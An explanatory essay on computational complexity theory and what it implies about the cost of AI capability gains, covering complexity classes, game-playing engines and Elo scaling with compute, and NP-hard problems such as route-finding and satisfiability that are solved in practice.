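# Computational complexity and the cost of making AI systems more capable

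## What complexity theory measures and what a capability gain could cost

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the problem gets larger. It followed computability theory, which studies what machines can compute at all. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is a property of the function itself, just as uncomputability is.

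A similar question is how the cost of making AI systems grows with their capability. Doubling a system's capability might double the cost, or quadruple it if cost grows with the square of capability. Cost might also grow exponentially, so that each further step up in capability requires a multiple of the resources needed for the step before. The answer matters most for a system that helps to build its own successor, which could improve quickly if cost grows in proportion to capability but would soon run short of resources if cost grows exponentially. Measurements can show which pattern has held so far, while a theorem, if there were one, would also cover designs that nobody has thought of yet.

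### Growth rates and constant factors

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of one kind. Sorting, for example, includes one question for every possible list. Each question has an input size, written n, which is the length of the list for sorting and the number of cities for planning a route. An algorithm is a step-by-step method that answers every question in the family. Theorists count its steps as a function of n and keep only how the count grows for large n, which they call its asymptotic growth. They describe a method that takes 5n² + 40n steps as "order n²". They drop the 40n because the squared term eventually becomes much larger, and the 5 because it depends on what a particular machine can do in one step.

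| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 10 the last two columns are nearly level. At n = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second takes a thousandth of a second with the n³ method and about 40 trillion years with the 2ⁿ method. In the same amount of time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle inputs ten times as large with the n³ method, but only about ten units larger with the 2ⁿ method, such as n = 60 instead of n = 50. For this reason theorists mainly distinguish between polynomial growth (n raised to some fixed power) and exponential growth.

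A growth rate describes running time on large enough inputs and leaves out the constant factor, which can matter more at the sizes people actually meet. A method that takes 1,000n³ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps for every n from 2 to 23. A much more extreme example is the new algorithms for 3-SAT that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some setting of the variables meets them all. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Yet Anthropic's version overtakes brute force only at sizes nobody will ever reach, above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). That figure comes from a small news site and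 deserves some caution, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is just as dismissive of the practical prospects. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch, he predicted that no version of the method will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

### P, NP and EXPTIME

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, even on the hardest input of each size. Theorists usually mean this worst-case complexity when they call a problem easy or hard without qualification.

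NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check 300 given names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try. The definition of NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that finding a round trip within a given distance limit proves that such a trip exists, but a long, unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there isn't one.

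EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some fixed power of n. It contains all of NP, since a computer with that much time can try every candidate proof. NP contains all of P.

To compare problems with one another, theorists use reductions. Take a map of towns and roads, and ask whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The travelling salesman problem starts instead from a distance for every pair of cities and a total budget, and asks whether some round trip through all the cities stays within the budget. A few lines of code turn the first problem into the second:

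1. For every pair of towns that a road joins, write down the distance 1.
2. For every other pair, write down the distance 2.
3. Set the budget to n, the number of towns.

A round trip through n towns has n legs, so it stays within the budget only if every leg has length 1, meaning that every leg is a road. The translation takes about n² steps, so a fast method for the travelling salesman problem would also give a fast method for Hamiltonian cycles. The travelling salesman problem is therefore at least as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. It is easy to get this direction backwards.

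A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1971, Stephen Cook found the first natural example, satisfiability, of which 3-SAT is a special case. Reductions have since linked tens of thousands of problems, so a fast general method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

### What theorists have proved and what they only believe

P and EXPTIME differ because some tasks can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time. In one such task, the input is the text of a program, n characters long. The task is to run the program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps and give the opposite of its answer, or "no" if it has not finished. A computer can do this in exponential time. If some program could do it in polynomial time, adding enough blank comments to its text would make 2ⁿ exceed its running time. The padded program, run on its own text, would then finish within 2ⁿ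 steps and have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no polynomial-time program can do the task. Mathematicians call this type of argument diagonalization.

The proof that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm extends to every EXPTIME-complete problem. Every problem in EXPTIME reduces to each of these, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would make it possible to solve the whole class in polynomial time. Exponential growth in the worst case is therefore proven for these problems rather than conjectured.

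P is conjectured to differ from NP. In a 2019 poll by Gasarch, 88% of respondents and 99% of the experts among them believed this, according to Forgacs's *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta*, which takes the numbers from Wikipedia. Diagonalization alone cannot settle the question. Suppose every computer had a black box that answers some fixed type of question in one step. The diagonalization argument that separates P from EXPTIME would still work, whichever box was chosen. But P equals NP with some boxes and differs from it with others, so an argument that works for every box cannot show whether the two are equal.

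In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime by "man or machine" and sees no viable approach at present. A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that do nothing resembling a search. He gives the example of a mock algorithm from Gasarch that supposedly decides whether a network contains a large group of mutual friends by comparing certain eigenvalues of its connection matrix. The algorithm does not work, but a proof has to rule out both it and infinitely many others like it. Theorists cannot yet show even that satisfiability has no algorithm that runs in time of order n², which should be far easier.

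Readers of the post objected that "infinitely many algorithms" cannot be the whole difficulty, since Turing's proof that no program can decide whether other programs halt also covers all algorithms. The objection seems right, but Fortnow's list of weaker statements that no one has proved after decades of trying is better evidence of the difficulty.

Events in the autumn of 2026 cast some doubt on Fortnow's forecast. In June he had described a huge chasm between the combinatorial puzzles that AI systems were solving and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that include P versus NP. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and by December Fortnow was describing another, the Riemann Hypothesis, as proved. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed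 in 1979.

That result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas on a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate determinants in polynomial time. Anthropic's paper shows that polynomial-size circuits that only add and multiply cannot calculate permanents, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Three separate proof-checking programs have accepted the argument, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Fortnow does not think the result brings P versus NP within reach, because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers.

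Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in late November. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the claims about 3-SAT, then raised it a point because of VP ≠ VNP. He would not guess whether a proof was a week or a year away. Fortnow held to his position in December. A reader replied that AI systems may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow was in effect predicting that centuries of human effort would not be enough. Fortnow had conceded in November that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. His technical reasons still look strong, but his timetable deserves less weight.

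The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture, but hundreds of papers rely on it to show that other problems have no fast algorithm, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. If OpenAI's claimed refutation stands, theorists will have to revisit those bounds. The experts who agreed to examine the proof, including two of the hypothesis's originators, asked that nobody treat their involvement as certification. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so they leave P versus NP open. Even an answer to that question might not settle much in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while neural networks still work well on the instances people care about.

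### Why general intelligence has no complexity class

The British engineer Adrian Bowyer (2017) asked on his blog what the computational complexity of general intelligence is, and considered two extremes. If it is linear, a computer ten times as big or as fast is ten times as smart, and he thought machines that design machines could then easily outstrip people. If it is exponential, a computer must be about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as big to be ten times as smart, and he thought such machines would struggle to find the resources. He guessed that it is exponential, because companies had increased their training data exponentially and got machines that were "a little bit smarter", and because evolution had needed three billion years to produce human intelligence.

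The figure of 22,000 depends on how smartness is measured and where the gain starts. If cost grows as e to the power of smartness, then going from smartness 1 to smartness 10 multiplies the cost by e⁹, or about 8,100. Going from 2 to 20, also a tenfold gain, multiplies it by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. "Ten times as smart" has no definite cost until somebody fixes a unit and a starting point, and a different choice of unit can even change the growth law.

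General intelligence does not fit the definitions for several reasons. The simplest is that complexity classes contain single problems, and general intelligence is a collection of tasks. If a theorist combined the tasks into one problem and classified it by the hardest task, including the task of finding the best route through any number of cities would make general intelligence NP-hard, and by that definition humans would not have it either.

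It also has no agreed input size. The length of the question in characters is a poor measure, because Fermat's Last Theorem and a sum of two small numbers each fit on one line. The hours a skilled person would need come closer to what people mean by a hard task, but they depend on the person and the tools available at the time, and no algorithm receives them as input.

An algorithm in the textbook sense must also answer every instance correctly, whereas a person or an AI system may translate well, diagnose most patients correctly and lose some games. Theorists have ways to account for partial success, such as approximate solutions and average-case complexity, which measures the resources needed on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. But there is no agreed distribution for "the tasks an intelligent being might face."

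Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter came closest to supplying one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they distilled many informal definitions of intelligence into a single formula. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every computable environment, and weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments therefore count more. The score is unsuitable for a growth law because it cannot exceed 1, so an agent that scores above one half can never become twice as intelligent. In addition, no algorithm can compute K in general, and the formula leaves out the agent's running time, whose growth Bowyer wanted to know.

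Bowyer proposed looking for the answer in biology. He would rank species by intelligence and plot the ranking against their numbers of neurons and connections between neurons. A ranking puts crows above ants but doesn't measure how much smarter they are, so the plot could show that more intelligence goes with more brain, but not whether the relationship is linear or exponential. Even with a proper scale of intelligence, animal brains would be evidence about only one method of producing it. A commenter on Bowyer's post suggested that people or computers might find a more efficient route to intelligence than evolution did, and Bowyer agreed that the complexity of the present approach would then become irrelevant. In complexity theory, a lower bound is a proof that no method can do better, which data about brains or existing machines cannot provide.

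An answer to Bowyer's question would therefore have to name the family of tasks, define their size, state what counts as success, specify which cost is meant, and cover all possible methods.

### Running, training and research cost

Bowyer distinguished two of the costs using the example of reading. A person takes years to learn to read but can then read a blog post in minutes. The years correspond to training cost, the computation and data used to produce a system by learning, and the minutes to running cost, the computation the finished system uses to solve one task. Research cost is the labour and computation used to find a better design or training method. Its counterpart in the reading example is the invention of the alphabet, which spared later pupils from memorising thousands of signs.

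A lower bound on one of these is not a lower bound on the others. Opening a combination lock takes a few seconds for someone who knows the code, but may take thousands of attempts for someone who doesn't. Machine learning has similar rules, which take little computation to apply but a lot to discover from examples. Parity functions are the standard example. A program can also be easy to create but impractical to run. In an afternoon, a programmer can write one that plays a board game perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. It needs no training and almost no research, but on a large board it would take billions of years to choose its first move.

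Research cost is the cost least connected to the theorems, as the history of matrix multiplication shows. This operation makes up most of the computation in a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered it to about 2.37. An OpenAI model reached 2.25 in October 2026. The next month OpenAI released a proof that the exponent cannot go lower, because any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The Russian site iXBT noted in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that no independent review had been announced and that the result does not make any actual computer faster. Lower bounds like this are so rare that Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's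 *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal.

If the proof holds, no further research can lower that exponent, but the bound doesn't measure how much effort the research takes. People took 55 years to get from 2.81 to 2.37, and no one could have predicted from the mathematics of n^2.25 that it would take that long or that a machine would make the last step.

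The computation used to train a system and the computation used to run it are firmly linked in one way, because training from scratch and then running the system on a question together form one long algorithm for that question. A worst-case lower bound for the problem therefore applies to the total computation, but not to training or running alone. The exception is when the training data contain answers that someone else has already worked out. A child who has memorised the multiplication table answers 7 × 8 without multiplying anything, and the hours spent memorising help with every later multiplication.

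## Chess and Go, exponentially hard in general and played at superhuman level

Theorists have proved that perfect play in some board games takes exponential time, yet computers beat the best human players at those games. Both can be true because the proofs cover every position on ever larger boards, while a program only has to outplay its opponent on one board of ordinary size.

### Theorems about large boards

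In *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that a generalised form of chess is EXPTIME-complete. They needed a generalised form because complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. Demaine and Hearn's survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version. The board has n × n squares and each side has one king, while the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns increase as a fractional power of n. The input is any arrangement of these pieces, and the question is who can force checkmate. The time needed to answer it provably grows exponentially in the worst case.

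The result depends on whether the rules limit how long a game can last. In Othello every move fills a square, so a game on an n × n board ends within n² moves. A computer can explore such a game one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so without a draw rule a game may last for exponentially many moves. Tournament players can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. Bläser and Czerner (2026) point out in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that chess with a generalised version of this rule is only PSPACE-complete. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof of exponential growth therefore applies only to chess without such a draw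 rule.

In Go, players place stones on a grid and remove enemy stones they have surrounded. In a situation called a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. Japanese rules forbid immediate recapture but still allow longer cycles when the board contains several kos. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under these rules is EXPTIME-complete. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position. Such a rule makes chess and checkers harder still, because players must consider the whole history of the game. Both become EXPSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

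Robson asked in 1984 whether the same is true of Go, and Bläser and Czerner gave the first partial answer in November 2026. They proved that Go is EXPSPACE-complete when the input contains the board and a small circuit that indicates, for any position, whether it has already occurred. The version with only a board position is still open. Their proof also uses only positions that can arise in a legal game, whereas Fraenkel and Lichtenstein suspected that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions."

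None of these theorems applies to a single fixed board. An 8 × 8 chessboard has a huge but finite number of positions, so a program could in principle look up the best move for each one in a table, in constant time. Without a draw rule, n × n checkers is EXPTIME-complete like chess, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that perfect play from the usual starting position on the 8 × 8 board leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem for most of the time since 1989, in a search space of 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* quotes Schaeffer as expecting chess to remain unsolved for a very long time unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough.

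A large search space does not prove that a game is hard. Fraenkel compared chess with Nim, in which players take turns removing tokens from heaps. A moderately large game of Nim has more possible moves than chess, but a player can find a winning move with simple arithmetic on the heap sizes. Chess on the ordinary board might also have an easy winning or drawing strategy that nobody has found. This seems unlikely after centuries of study, but the theorems about large boards do not rule it out.

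### How engines play without solving the game

A chess engine has limited time for each move. It looks ahead some number of turns, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simple example of how quickly the computation grows. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. A machine a hundred times as fast can therefore look only two turns further ahead in the same time. Engines get further by discarding unpromising moves early and by estimating positions better, though this takes more computation per position.

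IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could calculate 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, relies more on evaluating positions, which it learns to do by playing against itself. A neural network takes a board position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search then uses these numbers to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training adjusts the network towards the moves the search preferred and the results of the finished games. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. This moves much of the computation from play to training.

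Neither method guarantees the best move, but neither has to in order to beat human opponents. In an online discussion of Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, suggested that a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy might be unable to work out the winner and the margin of a Go game from a randomly chosen position. The commenter argued that an AI system could still beat people consistently, because the task is hard for them too. Gwern replied that this leaves open whether the two sides might be about equally good. A theorem that limits both players cannot show how far apart they are in skill, so one has to measure the gap.

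### Elo ratings and small advantages

Chess players measure it with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players can expect 0.5 each, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

Gwern's essay compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top chess engine of 2016. Under the Elo formula, the 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this score as a win rate. If Komodo won 94% of the games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But chess has many draws, and an expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of the games and draws 12%. Carlsen would then never win a match, and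 would draw about one in 40,000.

Small advantages also add up within a game. Suppose a simplified game consists of 101 independent exchanges, and whoever wins more of them wins the game. A player who wins just under 58% of the exchanges wins about 94% of games, and so about 99.8% of five-game matches. Moves in real chess are not independent, because a player who is ahead usually finds it easier to get further ahead, but the example illustrates how a small advantage per move can make winning nearly certain.

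The 476 points are less exact than they look. Elo ratings are relative, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, while engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and few games connect the two groups. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors.

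### What a rating point costs in computation

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much computing power programs needed to reach a given rating, using records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs from 1990 onwards. For chess, they used results against human players up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They fitted a straight line to ratings against the logarithm of computing power. In chess, with 31 observations, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, with 104 observations, the same increase was associated with 246 more points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

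The chess result probably overstates the contribution of hardware. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a line fitted to computing power alone also includes the effect of better software. The study mentions evidence that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994, with far less computing power than Deep Blue had. The study also measured computing power in chess by positions examined per second, which a programmer can raise on the same hardware by writing faster code.

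As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. The estimate for Go fell only to 209 points. The one for chess fell to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power accounted for just 3% of the variation. This check can miss some of the effect, since programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. More computing power certainly helps, and Deep Blue's designers planned on about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. But too many factors are mixed together in the historical record to determine precisely how much computing power a given gain in rating requires.

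Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, kept the software fixed and measured how playing strength changed with training computation. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and had them play 1,024 games per pairing. Between the levels of random and perfect play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.

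At these rates, a lead of 476 points would require the following increases in computation:

| Game and estimate | Elo points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 476 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, from rating levels (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | about 90 times |
| Chess, from changes in rating (Thompson and colleagues) | 93 | about 130,000 times |
| Go, from rating levels (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | about 90 times |
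| Go, from changes in rating (Thompson and colleagues) | 209 | about 190 times |
| Hex, training computation only (Jones) | 500 | about 9 times |

In every row, the computation required grows exponentially with the rating, partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten (leaving draws aside). A tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds by about four where it adds 242 points, and by about 18 where it adds 500. If one measures strength by odds instead of Elo, the computation required grows as a power of strength, and in Hex it grows more slowly than strength does.

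Jones summarised the result as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two-thirds of the games (the fitted slope gives 70%). The same rule holds in a toy game in which the number of random draws each player gets is proportional to its computation, and the highest number drawn wins. Jones suggested that training might similarly give a Hex player a pool of strategies, though he thought the match could be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros found the same straight-line relationship between Elo and the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). The pattern is therefore not limited to Hex, but all three games are small and have simple rules.

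Jones also found that, on the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times the training computation could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search computation per move. This held until the search was down to a single position. He had expected search to need much less computation than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Extra training is the better choice when a system will play many games, because training is done once, while search is repeated at every move.

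The chess records stop in 2019, and Jones trained each of his networks on a single consumer graphics card. The slopes from both studies are evidence about the programs of that time and should not be used to estimate what it would take to improve current ones.

### Beating people and playing perfectly

Hex allows a direct comparison between perfect play and superhuman play. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero and measured how far each network fell short. The training computation needed to match MoHex rose about sevenfold with each added row and column. Training a network to match it on the 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 19 × 19 board would take almost 100,000 years on the same card. The trend describes one method and is not a lower bound, since Hex is PSPACE-complete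 and so might in principle have a fast algorithm. Computers had already overtaken human players on large Hex boards in 2020, with far less computation than the trend predicts for perfect play.

In chess, Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3547 in 2021, 665 points above Carlsen's peak, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.98. Each further point was expensive, but the best human ratings rise slowly, so once engines had gained the lead, it became cheaper to keep. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and has fallen since. Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play, because there is no perfect chess program to set the zero point for ratings, as MoHex did for Hex.

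## Routing, satisfiability and protein folding, NP-hard problems that are solved in practice

Chess programs beat people without playing perfectly, because people cannot play perfectly either. Some writers nevertheless argue from complexity theory that AI systems will never be much better than people at many useful tasks, because those tasks are NP-hard.

### The argument from hardness

Gwern, who rejects the argument, reconstructs it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Slightly condensed, it has six premises:

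1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI system makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

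It would follow that AI will not change much. Few people have defended every step of the argument, but several have relied on some of them. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, used part of it in 2018 to argue that AI would not put everyone out of work. He wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so at least for now, people who can push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work." He cited NASA, which employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists today than it employed human calculators in the 1960s. Each improvement in computers brought new problems within reach, and people had to work out how to program them.

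The history is good evidence about demand for labour up to 2018, but the theorems do not determine who will do the work, because a problem that is hard for every computer is hard for people too. In October 2026 AI models produced new algorithms for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication, the kind of work Myhrvold had reserved for people. He had already given a different reason for doubt in March 2025. According to Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights*, he thought human-level AI still needed "three to five miracles" because AI systems could not create new abstract concepts and reason about them. That claim is about how much research is still needed and has little to do with NP-hardness. In Fortune (2023), a computer scientist gave a more cautious version of the complexity argument, saying that even a computer running at the physical speed limit would face obstacles because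 algorithms have limits, which is true but applies to brains as well.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, used complexity theory to argue against fears of superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness results apply to every possible method, however clever its inventor. He concluded that hard problems would constrain AI systems just as they constrain people. He also suggested using hard problems to build obstacles for AI systems, as cryptographers do for eavesdroppers, but admitted that he had not worked out how.

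Adams gives three examples of hard problems: the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete, which means they are NP-hard and also belong to NP. But engineers routinely solve large instances of the first two. Cryptography is a much better example, and it depends on more than NP-hardness.

### Gwern's and Aaronson's replies

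Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the premises are doubtful or false. He objects to the first premise because proofs of NP-hardness concern methods that must solve every instance exactly. An agent can often manage with a method that works on typical inputs, or with an answer close to the best. It can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person can follow white lines or barcodes on the floor.

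Gwern disputes the third premise by arguing that better code, specialised chips and more hardware can let one agent handle inputs several times as large as another can. This reply is weaker than he suggests, because faster hardware barely increases the manageable input size when every available method takes 2ⁿ steps. Extra hardware helps much more when the number of steps grows more slowly, so this reply depends on his first reply.

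He objects to the fourth and fifth premises because small advantages matter in competition. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a lot on its rivals by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. Such advantages also compound, as they do for an investor who beats the market by one percentage point every year. Against the sixth premise, he notes that a Go champion needs at least 15 years of training, while anyone with a program of that strength can copy it onto another computer. Billions of AI systems could change society even if none of them solved larger problems than a person can.

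A problem's complexity class gives a reasonable first estimate of its difficulty. Aaronson (2017) observes in *P ?= NP* that most of the problems in P that people care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time, while most of those outside P take exponential time with any known method. Gwern therefore goes too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about what people or AI systems can do.

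Aaronson agrees with Gwern on the comparison between people and machines. He writes that P versus NP has nothing to do with the differences between them, because if P differs from NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as to electronic computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

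### Routes through tens of thousands of cities

The travelling salesman problem is a good test of the second and third premises. A textbook method that avoids trying every tour still takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or more than 10³⁴ for 100 cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities and proved that no tour is shorter.

They did this without searching through the tours one by one. The usual approach begins with an easier problem:

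1. Give each pair of cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour goes directly between them and 0 means that it does not.
2. Require the numbers at each city to add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once.
3. Find the numbers that give the smallest total distance. Because fractions are allowed, a computer can do this quickly.
4. If the result contains fractions or several separate loops, add a condition that every real tour meets but this result does not, and solve the problem again.
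5. When no useful condition turns up, split the problem into two cases, one in which the tour uses a certain leg and one in which it does not.

Every real tour meets all the conditions, so the smallest total in the easier problem cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. Another program searches for good tours by swapping legs. If it finds a tour no longer than the smallest total in every case, no shorter tour exists. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but on real maps it often stays small enough to work through them all. The 85,900-city computation still took more than a century of processor time, spread over many machines.

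The mathematician William Cook and his colleagues used this approach to find the shortest walk through 49,687 British pubs. They proved that their tour of 63,739,687 metres is optimal, although the number of possible tours has more than 211,000 digits. Researchers can handle more places if they accept a small error. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Cook's group later found a tour of more than two million stars that was within about 0.0024% of the shortest.

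In 1954, the record for an exact solution was 49 cities. If computing time had grown as 2ⁿ, a trillionfold increase in computing power would have added only about 40 cities. The second and third premises are therefore false for maps.

### Formulas with millions of variables

Engineers translate many other problems into satisfiability, including checking chip designs and planning sequences of actions. A modern solver sets one variable to true or false, works out which other variables this forces, and continues until it has met all the conditions or reached a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a condition that forbids that combination, which can eliminate an enormous number of settings. It then goes back to an earlier choice and continues from there.

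In a 2012 study of planning quoted by Gwern, Jussi Rintanen's program found a plan for a set of satellites by solving a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions. This took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula, and the program never had to undo a choice. In an airport problem, it proved that no plan of a certain length existed, using a formula with 1.12 million variables and 108 million conditions. Rintanen described these as extreme cases, but typical formulas in his field still had up to two million variables.

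Much smaller formulas can defeat the same kind of solver. Suppose 21 pigeons must fit into 20 holes with no sharing, which is obviously impossible. The formula for this problem has 420 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole, and about 4,200 conditions. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind these solvers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The difficulty comes from the method, since a program with a rule for counting settles the question immediately.

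Nobody fully understands why industrial formulas are so much easier, but selection may be part of the reason. Programmers tune solvers for the formulas their users care about, users avoid translations that solvers handle badly, and researchers seldom publish failures. Aaronson adds that people don't attempt searches they consider hopeless. His examples are searches that someone might try if P equalled NP through a practical algorithm, such as looking for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia, or for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis up to a billion lines long. The second example is somewhat weaker now that a proof of the hypothesis has been reported, because it was found without a fast general method for finding proofs.

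### AlphaFold and the protein-folding problem

Ramez Naam, who argued that AI would not improve explosively, included some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In one simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and each bead either repels or attracts water. The task is to fold the string so that as many water-repelling beads as possible are next to one another. In 1998 theorists proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on both two- and three-dimensional grids.

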